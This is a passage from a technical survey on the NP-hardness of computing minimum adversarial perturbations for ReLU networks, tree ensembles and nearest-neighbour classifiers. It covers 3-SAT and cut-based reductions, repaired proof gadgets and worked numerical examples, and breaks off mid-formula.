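# The computational complexity of finding the smallest adversarial perturbation: ReLU networks, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour classifiers

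## The minimum adversarial perturbation and what it means for it to be NP-hard

A classifier is a function that gives every input one label from a fixed list, such as a digit from 0 to 9 for a scanned numeral, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that makes the classifier give it a different label. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, recall that for virtually any input that a deep neural network labels correctly, one can find a negligible change that makes the label wrong. They add that spammers have a strong incentive to look for such changes.

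The minimum adversarial perturbation is the smallest change to a given input that changes the classifier's label. Its size is a natural measure of robustness at that input, since every smaller change leaves the label the same. Computing it is NP-hard for two common families of classifier, neural networks of ReLU units and ensembles of decision trees, which means roughly that nobody expects a fast algorithm that works on every model. A fast algorithm does exist for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar stored example, but this stops being true under fairly modest changes to the setting.

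### The problem and its yes-or-no version

Write f for the classifier, z for the input and δ for the change. The problem is to

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(z + δ) ≠ f(z),

and ε* stands for the size of the smallest such δ. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, use this form. The same quantity goes by other names: Kantchelian and colleagues speak of optimal evasion, and *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025) of the robustness radius, the largest distance at which the label is still safe.

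The bars around δ stand for a norm, a measure of the size of the change, and the answer depends on which one. Suppose a classifier gives the label "positive" exactly when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2, and the input is (0, 0). Under ℓ∞, which records the largest change to any single feature, the minimum is 1, because adding 1 to both features suffices. Under ℓ2, ordinary Euclidean length, that same change has size √2, about 1.41. Under ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes, the minimum is 2. Under ℓ0, which only counts the features that change, it is 1 again, but now the best move is to raise one feature by 2 and leave the other alone. (If "positive" began strictly above 2, there would be no smallest change, only a limit that changes approach. The usual remedy is to let points on the boundary count as successes.)

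Complexity theory deals mostly with yes-or-no questions, so the minimisation problem needs a decision version: given the classifier, the input z and a radius r, does some perturbation of size at most r change the label? The answer is yes exactly when ε* ≤ r. Binary search turns a method for answering this question into a method for finding the minimum. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, ran this search on a small network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They started with the interval from 0 to the size of a perturbation they had already found. They then repeatedly queried a solver about a radius inside the interval and moved one end according to the answer, until the ends were less than 0.001 apart. For a starting interval of length 0.042, six halvings are enough, and each further decimal place takes three or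 four more queries.

Conversely, anyone who knows ε* can answer the decision question for any r by comparing r with ε*. So if the decision version is hard, the minimisation is too. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) uses the same argument for a related problem, finding the most damaging perturbation inside a fixed box.

### Bounds from above and from below

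An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the label, and the size of any it finds is an upper bound on ε*. Verification proves that no perturbation below some size changes the label, which makes that size a lower bound.

Wang and colleagues computed lower and upper bounds on the minimum perturbation, and its exact value, for a nearest-neighbour classifier on MNIST, averaging over 100 test digits under ℓ2. The lower bound, from a fast verification method, was 1.370, and the true minimum was 1.491. A crude attack that moved each digit towards the average image of another class needed 4.561, about three times the minimum. A much better attack matched the minimum to three decimals, but that attack alone could not show that no smaller perturbation existed. Proving that requires a lower bound equal to the upper bound, and a method is exact when it brings the two to the same value.

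For neural networks, the upper bound from an attack and the lower bound from a verifier usually differ. Attacks follow the slope of the network's output, and Carlini and colleagues found that this can lead them to a local minimum. In many instances, the true minimum was 30 or 40 per cent below the best perturbation the attack had found. Many verifiers are incomplete, meaning that they sometimes fail to confirm a safe radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with robustness guarantees built into their design, attributes the field's current focus on incomplete verification to the hardness of complete verification.

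### Three classifiers and the length of their descriptions

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it never takes more steps than some fixed power of the length of its input. Here the input is a full description of the model, together with z and r.

A ReLU network passes z through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values before it, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise, which is max(0, w·x + b). The class with the largest final output is the label. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network with three such units that computes the larger of two numbers as max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂). For the inputs 3 and 5, the units output 0, 5 and 0, and the total is 5. The length of a network's description is the number of its weights and constants times the number of digits each one takes. A weight of one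 million, for example, takes about twenty binary digits. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, instead multiplies the number of units by the length of the longest weight, and the two measures are polynomially related.

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature with a threshold, for instance by testing whether x₃ < 0.5, and sends the input down one of two branches until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. A tree ensemble adds the numbers from all its trees and takes the sign of the sum as the label. Its description length is the total number of nodes plus, again, the digits of the thresholds and leaf values. Computing a label takes time at most proportional to the size of the model.

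The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, or 1-NN, has no weights. It stores n training examples with d features each and gives an input the label of the nearest example, so its description is n times d numbers long. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, at 784 pixels each, that is about 47 million numbers. To count as polynomial-time, an algorithm for 1-NN has to be polynomial in n and d together. An algorithm that needs about n^(d/2) steps does not qualify because d is in the exponent, which makes it fast for two features but impractical for 784.

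### NP, coNP and a formula with three clauses

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has a certificate, meaning evidence of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Finding a certificate may be far harder than checking it.

The standard example is 3-SAT. An instance is a list of clauses, each of which joins three literals by "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true at once. Here is an instance from Bollig's notes, with the variables renamed:

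(a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬c) ∧ (¬b ∨ c ∨ d)

Setting all four variables to false violates the first clause. Setting b and c to true satisfies all three clauses, whatever a and d are, which is easy to check. Four variables have only 16 possible assignments, ten of which work, but 300 variables have 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits. Every known algorithm takes exponential time on some formulas.

A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. To show that the perturbation problem is hard, the reduction must go from a known hard problem, such as 3-SAT, to the perturbation problem. Suppose a reduction turns every 3-SAT formula into a classifier, an input and a radius, such that an adversarial perturbation exists within the radius exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. A fast algorithm for adversarial perturbations would then also solve 3-SAT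 fast. Since every problem in NP reduces to 3-SAT, the perturbation problem would be at least as hard as every problem in NP, which is what NP-hard means. A yes-or-no problem that is NP-hard and also in NP is NP-complete. The answer to the minimisation problem is a number, so that problem is called NP-hard rather than NP-complete.

Deciding whether a small adversarial perturbation exists is in NP if every yes answer has a short certificate that can be checked quickly. The natural certificate is the perturbed input, which can be checked by running the classifier on it once. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) uses this argument for networks whose inputs and units take only the values −1 and +1. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, gave the same argument for ReLU networks, whose inputs are real-valued. Sälzer and Lange (2022),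 in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that this argument doesn't show the certificate is short, because it doesn't rule out that the required input has an enormous number of digits.

Their repair uses a different certificate, which records whether each ReLU unit is on (it passes its sum along) or off (it outputs 0). Once this pattern is fixed, every unit is either constant or an ordinary weighted sum, so the question becomes a system of linear inequalities, which linear programming can solve in polynomial time. Wurm applies the same certificate to robustness at a given input under ℓ1 and ℓ∞. His proof does not extend to ℓ2, because linear inequalities cannot describe the curved surface of a Euclidean ball, but the certificate still works. With the pattern fixed, the closest label-changing point is the solution of a convex quadratic programme (minimising squared length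 subject to linear inequalities), which can also be solved in polynomial time.

The opposite claim, that the input is robust within radius r, covers every perturbation in the ball. One counterexample refutes it, but nobody knows a short certificate that would confirm it in general. Questions whose "no" answers have short certificates form the class coNP. Bollig shows that for ReLU networks the "there exists" questions are NP-complete and the "for all" questions are coNP-complete. The common statement that verifying robustness is NP-complete, found for instance in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), is therefore slightly imprecise. The distinction makes no difference to a complete solver, which settles both questions with the same search and only reverses the answer. It matters to anyone who wants evidence, because checking an adversarial example takes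 one run of the classifier, while a proof of robustness may be as long as the search that produced it.

### Any input, a nearby input, the nearest input

The literature tends to conflate three questions: whether the classifier gives any input a different label from z, whether it does so for an input within distance r of z, and how far the closest such input is from z. An algorithm that computes the closest distance also answers the first two questions, so if deciding whether such an input exists is hard, finding the minimum is hard too.

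For tree ensembles, it is hard even to decide whether an adversarial input exists at any distance. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that deciding whether some input gives an ensemble a positive sum is NP-complete. This problem doesn't involve distance, so finding the minimum perturbation is hard under any norm. For 1-NN, existence is trivial because any stored example with a different label is itself an input with a different label. Any hardness for 1-NN would therefore have to come from distance.

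The hardness theorem usually cited for ReLU networks, by Katz and colleagues, covers arbitrary linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. Robustness around a given point is a special case, and special cases of hard problems are often easy, so the theorem does not by itself show that checking robustness is hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) constructs a network whose output can pass a threshold near a chosen point exactly when a given formula has a satisfying assignment, which is enough to close this small gap.

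### How much a hardness result rules out

If P ≠ NP, as most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved, NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm that is correct for every model in the class and every input. It does not imply that any particular network is difficult. Sälzer and Lange point out that the ReLU problem becomes polynomial when the number of ReLU units has a fixed bound, since an algorithm can then try every on/off pattern. With 20 units there are about a million patterns. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied have 300 units each, which gives far too many patterns to enumerate, but their solver proved several properties of these networks because it could ignore most of the units most of the time. Directly after their hardness proof, Kantchelian and colleagues remark that the ensembles that common training methods produce may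 be easy in practice.

The running time of an exact method can depend on how a network was trained as well as on its size. According to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), one exact method was fast on networks trained to be provably robust and much slower on ordinarily trained networks.

Exact verification can be hard even when the network's weights are not finely balanced. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that, after random noise is added to every weight and constant, no exact verifier can run in expected polynomial time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP efficiently. The starting network is still a worst case, so trained networks may well be easier to verify, but noise alone does not make them so. Approximating the minimum perturbation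 can also be hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that under ℓ1, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about ln n of the true minimum, where n is the number of neurons. For a thousand neurons ln n is roughly 7, but the theorem describes how the factor grows with n and does not fix the constant for a network of any given size.

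Wang and colleagues cite the hardness of finding the minimum perturbation for ReLU networks and tree ensembles, ask whether 1-NN is hard as well, and find that the minimum for 1-NN takes only polynomial time. There was some reason to expect hardness. Under Euclidean distance, 1-NN divides the input space into Voronoi cells, one for each stored example, and each cell holds the points nearer to that example than to any other. The obvious way to find the closest point with another label is to construct these cells and measure the distance to each, but for n examples with d features the construction takes on the order of n log n + n^⌈d/2⌉ steps, which is exponential in d. The nearest point of a cell may also lie where many of its walls meet, and the number of such meeting places can be exponential too.

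## ReLU networks: writing a logical formula into a network

The hardness proof for ReLU networks goes back to an appendix in which Katz and colleagues translate 3-SAT formulas into networks. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the weights encode the clauses. A satisfying assignment is then an input that brings the output to a particular value. The originally published proof had two errors, one in the argument that the problem is NP-hard and one in the argument that it is in NP. Both have been repaired, and the theorem stands.

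### Literals, clauses and the conjunction

Suppose for the moment that inputs can only be 0 or 1. The literal x is the input itself, and ¬x is 1 − x. For a clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃ the network computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

If all three literals are 0, the ReLU unit outputs 1 and y is 0. If at least one literal is 1, the unit outputs 0 and y is 1. The clause needs a ReLU unit because the sum inside it is negative when two or three literals are true, and the unit still outputs 0. A plain sum would equal the number of true literals, so a clause with three of them could make up for a clause with none.

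The conjunction needs no further units, because the network adds the values of its m clauses and the total is m exactly when every clause holds. The formula from the previous section was (a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬c) ∧ (¬b ∨ c ∨ d). When b and c are true and a and d are false, the literals in the three clauses sum to 2, 2 and 1, so each clause has the value 1 and the output is 3. When all four variables are false, the sums are 0, 2 and 1, so the first clause has the value 0 and the output is 2. Finding a 0/1 input with output m is therefore the same task as finding a satisfying assignment.

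### Forcing the inputs to 0 or 1

The inputs of a ReLU network are real numbers, however, and linear constraints can confine an input to the interval from 0 to 1 but not to just the values 0 and 1. If every input is ½, then every literal has the value ½, negated or not, and the literals in each three-literal clause sum to 1½. Every clause unit then outputs 0, so every clause has the value 1 and the network outputs m. The all-½ point therefore "satisfies" every formula, including unsatisfiable ones.

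Katz and colleagues saw the need for an extra gadget. For a very small number ε they compute

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for each input x, and require the result to lie between 0 and ε. They claim that this happens only when x is within ε of 0 or of 1. But Sälzer and Lange showed that it happens for every x between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.01, the expression starts at 0.01 when x = 0, falls to 0 at x = 0.01, stays there until x = 0.99, and climbs back to 0.01 at x = 1. It never leaves the permitted range. The gadget excludes nothing, the midpoint passes, and the translated question has the answer yes whatever the formula. Sälzer and Lange found a related fault in a later proof by Ruan and colleagues, which used the sign of a number as its truth value and so let in real-valued solutions that match no assignment.

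The repair is short. Sälzer and Lange require

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ = 0.

The first two terms add up to |x − ½|, which equals ½ only at 0 and 1. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, which also points out the error, uses the condition x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0. Its left side equals x up to ½ and 1 − x beyond it, so it is zero only at 0 and 1. This expression is the negative of the earlier one, but it needs one ReLU unit instead of two. Katz and colleagues also corrected the gadget in a later extended version of their article.

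The repaired construction is also useful for testing verification software, because whoever builds the formula can know in advance whether it is satisfiable, and so knows the right answer for the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* does this with 96 problems, built from formulas with 5 to 144 variables and between one and six times as many clauses. For half of them, the paper first chooses an assignment and then draws random clauses that it satisfies. For the other half, it starts with the contradiction x₁ ∧ ¬x₁ and repeatedly replaces some clause c with the pair c ∨ x and c ∨ ¬x, which keeps the formula unsatisfiable.

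### From an output condition to a changed label

An adversarial perturbation is only a special case of the input-output properties in the theorem of Katz and colleagues. The permitted inputs must form a ball around a given input, and only the top-scoring label matters. Because a label depends on a comparison between outputs, satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas must lead to outputs on opposite sides of a threshold, and a condition like "exactly m" cannot be used.

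The ball is easy to arrange. Start at z = (½, …, ½) and allow perturbations of ℓ∞ size at most ½. The permitted inputs then fill the cube from 0 to 1 in each of the n coordinates, and each of the 2ⁿ assignments is a corner of that cube. For the threshold, add the clause units and the tents into a single penalty:

g(x) = Σ ReLU(1 − sum of literals) + M · Σ (xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1))

The first sum runs over the m clauses, the second over the n variables, and M is a constant no smaller than m. The network assigns label A where g is at least ½ and label B where g is lower. Two outputs are enough for this, one equal to g and one fixed at ½. At the starting point z, the clause terms are 0 and every tent is at its peak, so g(z) = Mn/2 and the label is A.

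Rounding an input never raises g. We move one coordinate of any point in the cube to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, and call the distance t. Assuming no clause contains a variable twice, the sum of literals changes by t in each clause that contains this variable, so each of those clause terms rises by at most t. At most m clauses contain the variable, so the clause terms together rise by at most mt. The variable's tent drops by t, which lowers g by Mt, and Mt is at least mt. Rounding the coordinates one after another therefore leads to a corner of the cube where g is no higher than at the original point.

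At a corner, all the tents are 0. Each clause term is 1 if the assignment violates the clause and 0 otherwise, so g counts the violated clauses. The minimum of g over the cube is therefore the smallest number of clauses that any assignment violates, which is 0 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 1 if it is not. The label B occurs within distance ½ of z exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The network needs only m + 2n units and modest weights, so the translation is fast, and deciding whether a perturbation of a given size changes the label is therefore NP-hard.

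This argument uses ℓ∞, but one extra layer at the input extends it to the other norms. The layer replaces each xᵢ with ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(xᵢ − 1), which leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged and moves all others to the nearer endpoint. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the network then outputs A everywhere, and if it is satisfiable, the network outputs B at some corner of the cube, at distance n/2 from z under ℓ1 and √n/2 under ℓ2. Wurm generalises this to any ReLU network by adding layers that leave an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ ball unchanged and map the points around it into the ball. This transfers hardness from these two norms to every p-norm with p ≥ 1.

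### A network with two inputs

Take the formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂). Its only satisfying assignment is (1, 1). Clauses with two literals keep the arithmetic short. Formulas that contain only such clauses are in fact easy to decide, so hardness needs the third literal, but the network works in the same way. After simplification the three clause terms are

ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

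Adding a fourth clause, ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂, whose term is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), rules out (1, 1) and makes the formula unsatisfiable. The value M = 4 is large enough for both versions.

| Input | Three clause terms | Fourth clause term | Tents times 4 | g, three clauses | g, four clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
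| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.95, 0.95) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

With three clauses, g falls below ½ only in a small region of the cube around (1, 1). With four clauses, every corner violates exactly one clause, and g is at least 1 throughout the cube. The last row shows the effect of rounding one coordinate at a time. For the four-clause formula, moving from (0.9, 0.4) to (0.9, 0) lowers g from 2.8 to 1.4, and moving on to (1, 0) lowers it to 1. Over the two moves, the clause terms rise from 0.8 to 1, but the tents fall from 2 to 0.

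The top row shows why the tents are needed. At (½, ½) all four clause terms are 0, so a network made only of clause terms would have g = 0 at the starting point for both the satisfiable and the unsatisfiable formula.

The minimum adversarial perturbation can be calculated for both networks. A change of ℓ∞ size r below ½ leaves each coordinate at least ½ − r away from 0 and from 1, so the tents contribute at least 8(½ − r). This is ½ or more until r passes 7/16, or about 0.44. On the straight line from (½, ½) to (1, 1) the three clause terms are all 0, so for the satisfiable formula the label begins to change at exactly 7/16. For the unsatisfiable formula the label changes only outside the cube, where the tents turn negative, and the corresponding value is 7/12, about 0.58. Both values are limits, because the label changes only strictly below the threshold. An algorithm for computing the perturbation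 size could therefore decide satisfiability by checking whether the minimum is below ½.

### One hidden layer is enough

A natural suspicion is that the difficulty comes from depth, from many layers feeding into each other. Sälzer and Lange ruled this out in the same work in which they first published their repairs, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). Their network has a single hidden layer and a single output,

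y = Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ ReLU(1 − sum of literals),

where two ReLU units produce each absolute value, so that the layer has 2n + m units. The inputs must lie between 0 and 1, and the question is whether y can equal n/2. The first sum reaches n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1, and the second sum can only lower the total. So y equals n/2 at satisfying assignments and nowhere else.

This is nearly the network of the last two subsections. A tent is ½ − |xᵢ − ½|, so y = n/2 − g with M = 1. Sälzer and Lange state their result for the exact condition y = n/2, which is not a choice between labels, but their network also has the necessary gap. If the formula is unsatisfiable, rounding any point x of the cube to a corner gives a corner that violates some clause. If the rounding moves the three variables in that clause by distances t₁, t₂ and t₃, then the clause's literals have the values t₁, t₂ and t₃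 at x. The clause term is therefore at least 1 − t₁ − t₂ − t₃, and the three tents contribute t₁ + t₂ + t₃, so their sum is at least 1.

So if the formula is unsatisfiable, y never exceeds n/2 − 1, and a threshold at n/2 − ½ makes this one-layer network a hard case of the perturbation problem. The larger M used earlier simplifies the rounding argument and lets the minimum of g count violated clauses, but hardness does not depend on it.

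### Four definitions of robustness

The condition that no input within distance r gets another label is one of several called robustness. Wurm distinguishes four, each for a given input z and radius r. A network has classification robustness if every input within r of z gets a specified label. It has arbitrary classification robustness if all these inputs get the same label, whichever it is. Standard robustness requires that the outputs for every input within r of z differ from the outputs at z by at most δ. Lipschitz robustness requires that they differ by at most L times the input's distance from z.

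For ReLU networks, the first two are equivalent. The ball contains z, so the only label all its points can share is the label of z, which one run of the network computes. Wurm distinguishes them because with some other activation functions, such as ones similar to the exponential, no known algorithm can always tell which of two outputs is larger. Standard robustness is a different property, because a network's outputs can change a lot without changing the label, and a tiny change can switch the label when two outputs are almost equal.

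Wurm proves that classification robustness, standard robustness and Lipschitz robustness under the ℓ∞ norm are all coNP-complete for ReLU networks. He also starts from 3-SAT, but handles the midpoint differently. The network first clips each input x to the range from 0 to 1, then gives the literal x the value 2·ReLU(x − ½) and the literal ¬x the value 2·ReLU(½ − x). At least one of these values is always 0, and both are 0 at the midpoint. The all-½ point therefore satisfies no clause, whereas it satisfied every clause in the construction of Katz and colleagues. For each clause, the network adds the values of the literals and caps the sum at 1. The output is the total over all m clauses, which can reach m if the formula is satisfiable and is otherwise at most m − 1.

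Wurm proves that classification robustness is hard by a reduction through the problem of deciding whether two networks compute the same function, and the resulting robustness problem has an infinite radius. His definition allows this, so the theorem is correct, but it only shows that it is hard to find an input with a different label at any distance, not within a small one. The network built from g has radius ½, so it shows hardness for a bounded perturbation too.

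The argument for Lipschitz robustness fails as written. It assumes that the output grows linearly from the midpoint to the corners of the cube, but a clause with three true literals reaches its cap a third of the way out. For example, the formula with all eight possible clauses on three variables is unsatisfiable, so the proof needs the output to grow at most 15 times as fast as the distance from the midpoint. Towards (1, 1, 1), it at first grows 24 times as fast. A simple fix is to use the output h(x) = ReLU(½ − g(x)). If the formula is unsatisfiable, h is 0 on the whole cube. If it is satisfiable, h rises from 0 at z to ½ at some corner, at distance ½. Standard robustness with δ = ¼ and Lipschitz robustness with L = ½ then both fail exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

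Wurm also considers global versions, which require robustness at every input. These make sense for outputs but hardly for labels, because a small perturbation can change the label of any input close to the border between two labels. A global guarantee would need a strip between the two regions in which either label is acceptable, and he remarks that ordinary training does not produce such networks.

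### The certificate for a yes answer

Membership in NP, where the second error lay, rests on the repaired certificate from the previous section, a record of which ReLU units are on and which are off. The three-clause network above shows what such a certificate looks like. Within the cube, five of its units can be in either state, the three clause units and the two that compute ReLU(2xᵢ − 1). Suppose the certificate states that the second clause unit is on, the other two clause units are off, and both remaining units are on. Then

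g(x) = (x₁ − x₂) + 4(2 − x₁ − x₂) = 8 − 3x₁ − 5x₂,

and the pattern is valid where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ ≥ x₂ and both inputs lie between ½ and 1. Linear programming finds the minimum of this expression under these inequalities, which is 0 at (1, 1). That is below ½, so the label changes, and five bits were enough to prove it. Without the certificate there are 32 patterns to consider, and in general 2 to the power m + n.

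Sälzer and Lange also obtain the missing bound on the number of digits in the input, as a by-product. When a linear programme with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the programme. Once the right pattern is fixed, the network becomes such a programme, so if a suitable input exists, one with a short description exists too. The input itself is therefore a valid certificate, as Katz and colleagues proposed, although their extended version left this part of the argument uncorrected. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) describes the repairs as mainly a matter of representing real numbers. That description fits the NP argument, but the faulty gadget was more serious because it made the reduction give wrong answers.

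Sälzer and Lange examine a seemingly shorter proof of membership in NP and find that it does not work in general. The proof translates the network into a mixed-integer linear programme, in which some variables must be whole numbers, with one 0/1 variable for the state of each unit. The key inequalities contain a constant that must exceed every value the unit can take, and such a constant may not exist if the inputs are unbounded. It does exist for adversarial perturbations, because the perturbation radius bounds the inputs.

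The on/off certificate extends to any activation function made of finitely many straight pieces, because it can list the piece each unit uses. If every unit just outputs its weighted sum, no such list is needed, and Wurm shows that all four kinds of robustness can be decided in polynomial time under ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

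## Which simplifications of the network leave the problem hard

The hard networks of the previous section look contrived, because their weights encode a logical formula and training on photographs would not produce them. The hardness might therefore depend on some feature that one could forbid, such as nonlinear units, several outputs, the requirement of an exact answer or finely balanced weights. Removing these features one at a time shows which matter.

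### No ReLU units

If every unit outputs its weighted sum unchanged, the whole network is an affine map, and each label's score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The current label's lead over a rival is then also affine, say a·x + b, and the rival catches up when the lead falls to 0. A perturbation of size ε can lower a·x by at most ε times the dual norm of a, which is the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ perturbations, the ℓ∞ norm for ℓ1 perturbations, and the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 perturbations. The smallest perturbation that lets this rival catch up therefore has size equal to the current lead divided by that dual norm. If a = (3, −4) and the lead at the input is 6, this is 6/7 under ℓ∞, 6/5 under ℓ2 and 6/4 under ℓ1. With ten labels there are nine rivals, and the size of the minimum adversarial perturbation is the smallest of the nine quotients.

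If the inputs have extra limits, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, the formula no longer applies, but the problem remains tractable. It becomes a linear programme under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ and a convex quadratic programme under ℓ2.

Many ReLU networks are affine near a given input. For a given ball around the input, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* sorts the units into those that are on throughout the ball, those that are off throughout, and those that could be either. If the last group is empty, the network is affine on the ball and the dual-norm formula applies there. Otherwise, it is enough to try the on/off patterns of the units in that group, so a network can be hard only if it has many such units.

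### One hidden layer and one output

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove hardness for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. They say earlier proofs left this case open, because the proof of Katz and colleagues used one hidden layer but more outputs than inputs, and a later one used a single output but any number of layers. This slightly overstates the novelty, since Sälzer and Lange's network already had one hidden layer and one output, and replacing their exact condition with a threshold covers the case where the inputs fill a cube. Froese and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorem follows from a 2021 result by Kulmburg and Althoff about zonotopes, which are sums of line segments, but they give a much more direct proof that works for almost any set of permitted inputs.

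They encode a weighted graph instead of a formula. A cut divides the nodes of the graph into two groups, and its weight is the sum of the weights of all edges between the groups. Since weights may be negative, it is not obvious whether any cut has positive weight, and deciding this is NP-complete. The network has one input per node and two ReLU units per edge, both with the edge's weight as their output weight:

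φ(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ · (ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ)) = Σ wᵢⱼ · |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Setting the inputs to 1 for one group and 0 for the other makes the output equal to the weight of the cut.

Fractional inputs complicated the 3-SAT constructions but cause no difficulty here. For any point x with coordinates between 0 and 1, each level t splits the nodes into those with xᵢ > t and the rest. As t moves from 0 to 1, the edge between i and j is cut over a length of |xᵢ − xⱼ|, so φ(x) is the average weight of these cuts over all levels. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so if no cut has positive weight, φ is not positive at any such point.

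The proof reduces from the NP-hard problem Densest Cut, which asks whether some division of a graph has more than a fraction a/b of the pairs across it joined by an edge. Up to a common factor, the reduction gives joined pairs the weight b − a and all other pairs the weight −a. For example, suppose a graph has three nodes, its only edge joins nodes 1 and 2, and the fraction is 2/5. The weights are then 3 for the pair {1, 2} and −2 for the other two pairs. Splitting off node 1 gives a cut of weight 3 − 2 = 1, and one of the two pairs across it is joined, which is more than 2/5. If the fraction is 1/2 instead, the weights are 1, −1 and −1, and the three cuts weigh 0, 0 and −2. None is positive, so the answer is no. With the fraction 2/5, the first network's output at the fractional point (1, 0.4, 0) is 3 · 0.6 − 2 · 1 − 2 · 0.4 = −1. This equals the average weight of the cuts at levels between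 0 and 1. Levels below 0.4 split off node 3, with weight −4, and levels above it split off node 1, with weight 1, so the average is 0.4 · (−4) + 0.6 · 1 = −1.

Halving x halves φ(x), because the network has no bias terms. If φ is positive anywhere, it is therefore also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin, and adding suitable bias terms moves the origin to any chosen input. The proof therefore doesn't need the permitted inputs to form a cube. For any permitted set that contains a ball, however small, deciding whether the output can exceed a given threshold is NP-hard. Froese and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from the ReLU layer, not from the shape of the input set.

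In that version the starting point lies exactly on the threshold. We get an ordinary perturbation problem if we start at the origin and the label changes where φ reaches ½. An ℓ∞ change of size r spreads the inputs over a range of at most 2r, so the maximum of φ is 2rW, where W is the largest weight of any cut. If W is positive, the minimum adversarial perturbation is exactly 1/(4W). For the weights 3, −2 and −2 it is ¼, at the point (¼, −¼, −¼). For the weights 1, −1 and −1 no perturbation of any size changes the label.

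### Output weights that are all positive

The cut network has both positive and negative output weights, so a further simplification would be to allow only positive ones. A network with one hidden layer then computes a convex function. This makes verification easy in one direction, because a linear or convex quadratic programme with one extra variable for each ReLU unit can find the nearest input where the output falls to a threshold.

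Maximising φ remains hard. If every edge has weight 1, the largest value of φ on the cube is the number of edges in the largest cut of the graph. Finding that number is MAX-CUT, another standard NP-hard problem, as Soltanalian remarks in passing. An input below the threshold may therefore be hard to verify, even though an input above it is easy.

### Approximate answers

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* proves that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the minimum ℓ1 perturbation of a ReLU network with n neurons within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where o(1) shrinks to 0 as n grows. Under the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time, even a running time of 2^(o(n^c)) is not enough to achieve this factor, for some fixed c between 0 and 1. Upper and lower bounds are equally hard to guarantee,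 because dividing an upper bound by its guaranteed factor gives a lower bound with the same guarantee.

The proof starts from the set cover problem, which is to find the fewest of d given sets that together contain every element. It is NP-hard to approximate the size of this smallest cover within the same logarithmic factor, where n is the number of elements. The network has one input per set, and every input starts at 0. Raising an input to 1 selects its set and adds 1 to the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation. A unit for each element checks whether some selected set contains it, and the output is positive when every element passes. If inputs could only be 0 or 1, the minimum ℓ1 norm would equal the size of the smallest cover.

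Real-valued inputs again allow cheating. Take the elements 1, 2 and 3 and the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. Any cover needs two sets, but half of each set gives every element a total of 1 at a cost of only 1½. The proof therefore passes each input u through

−max(0, 1/d − u) + max(0, u − 1 + 1/d),

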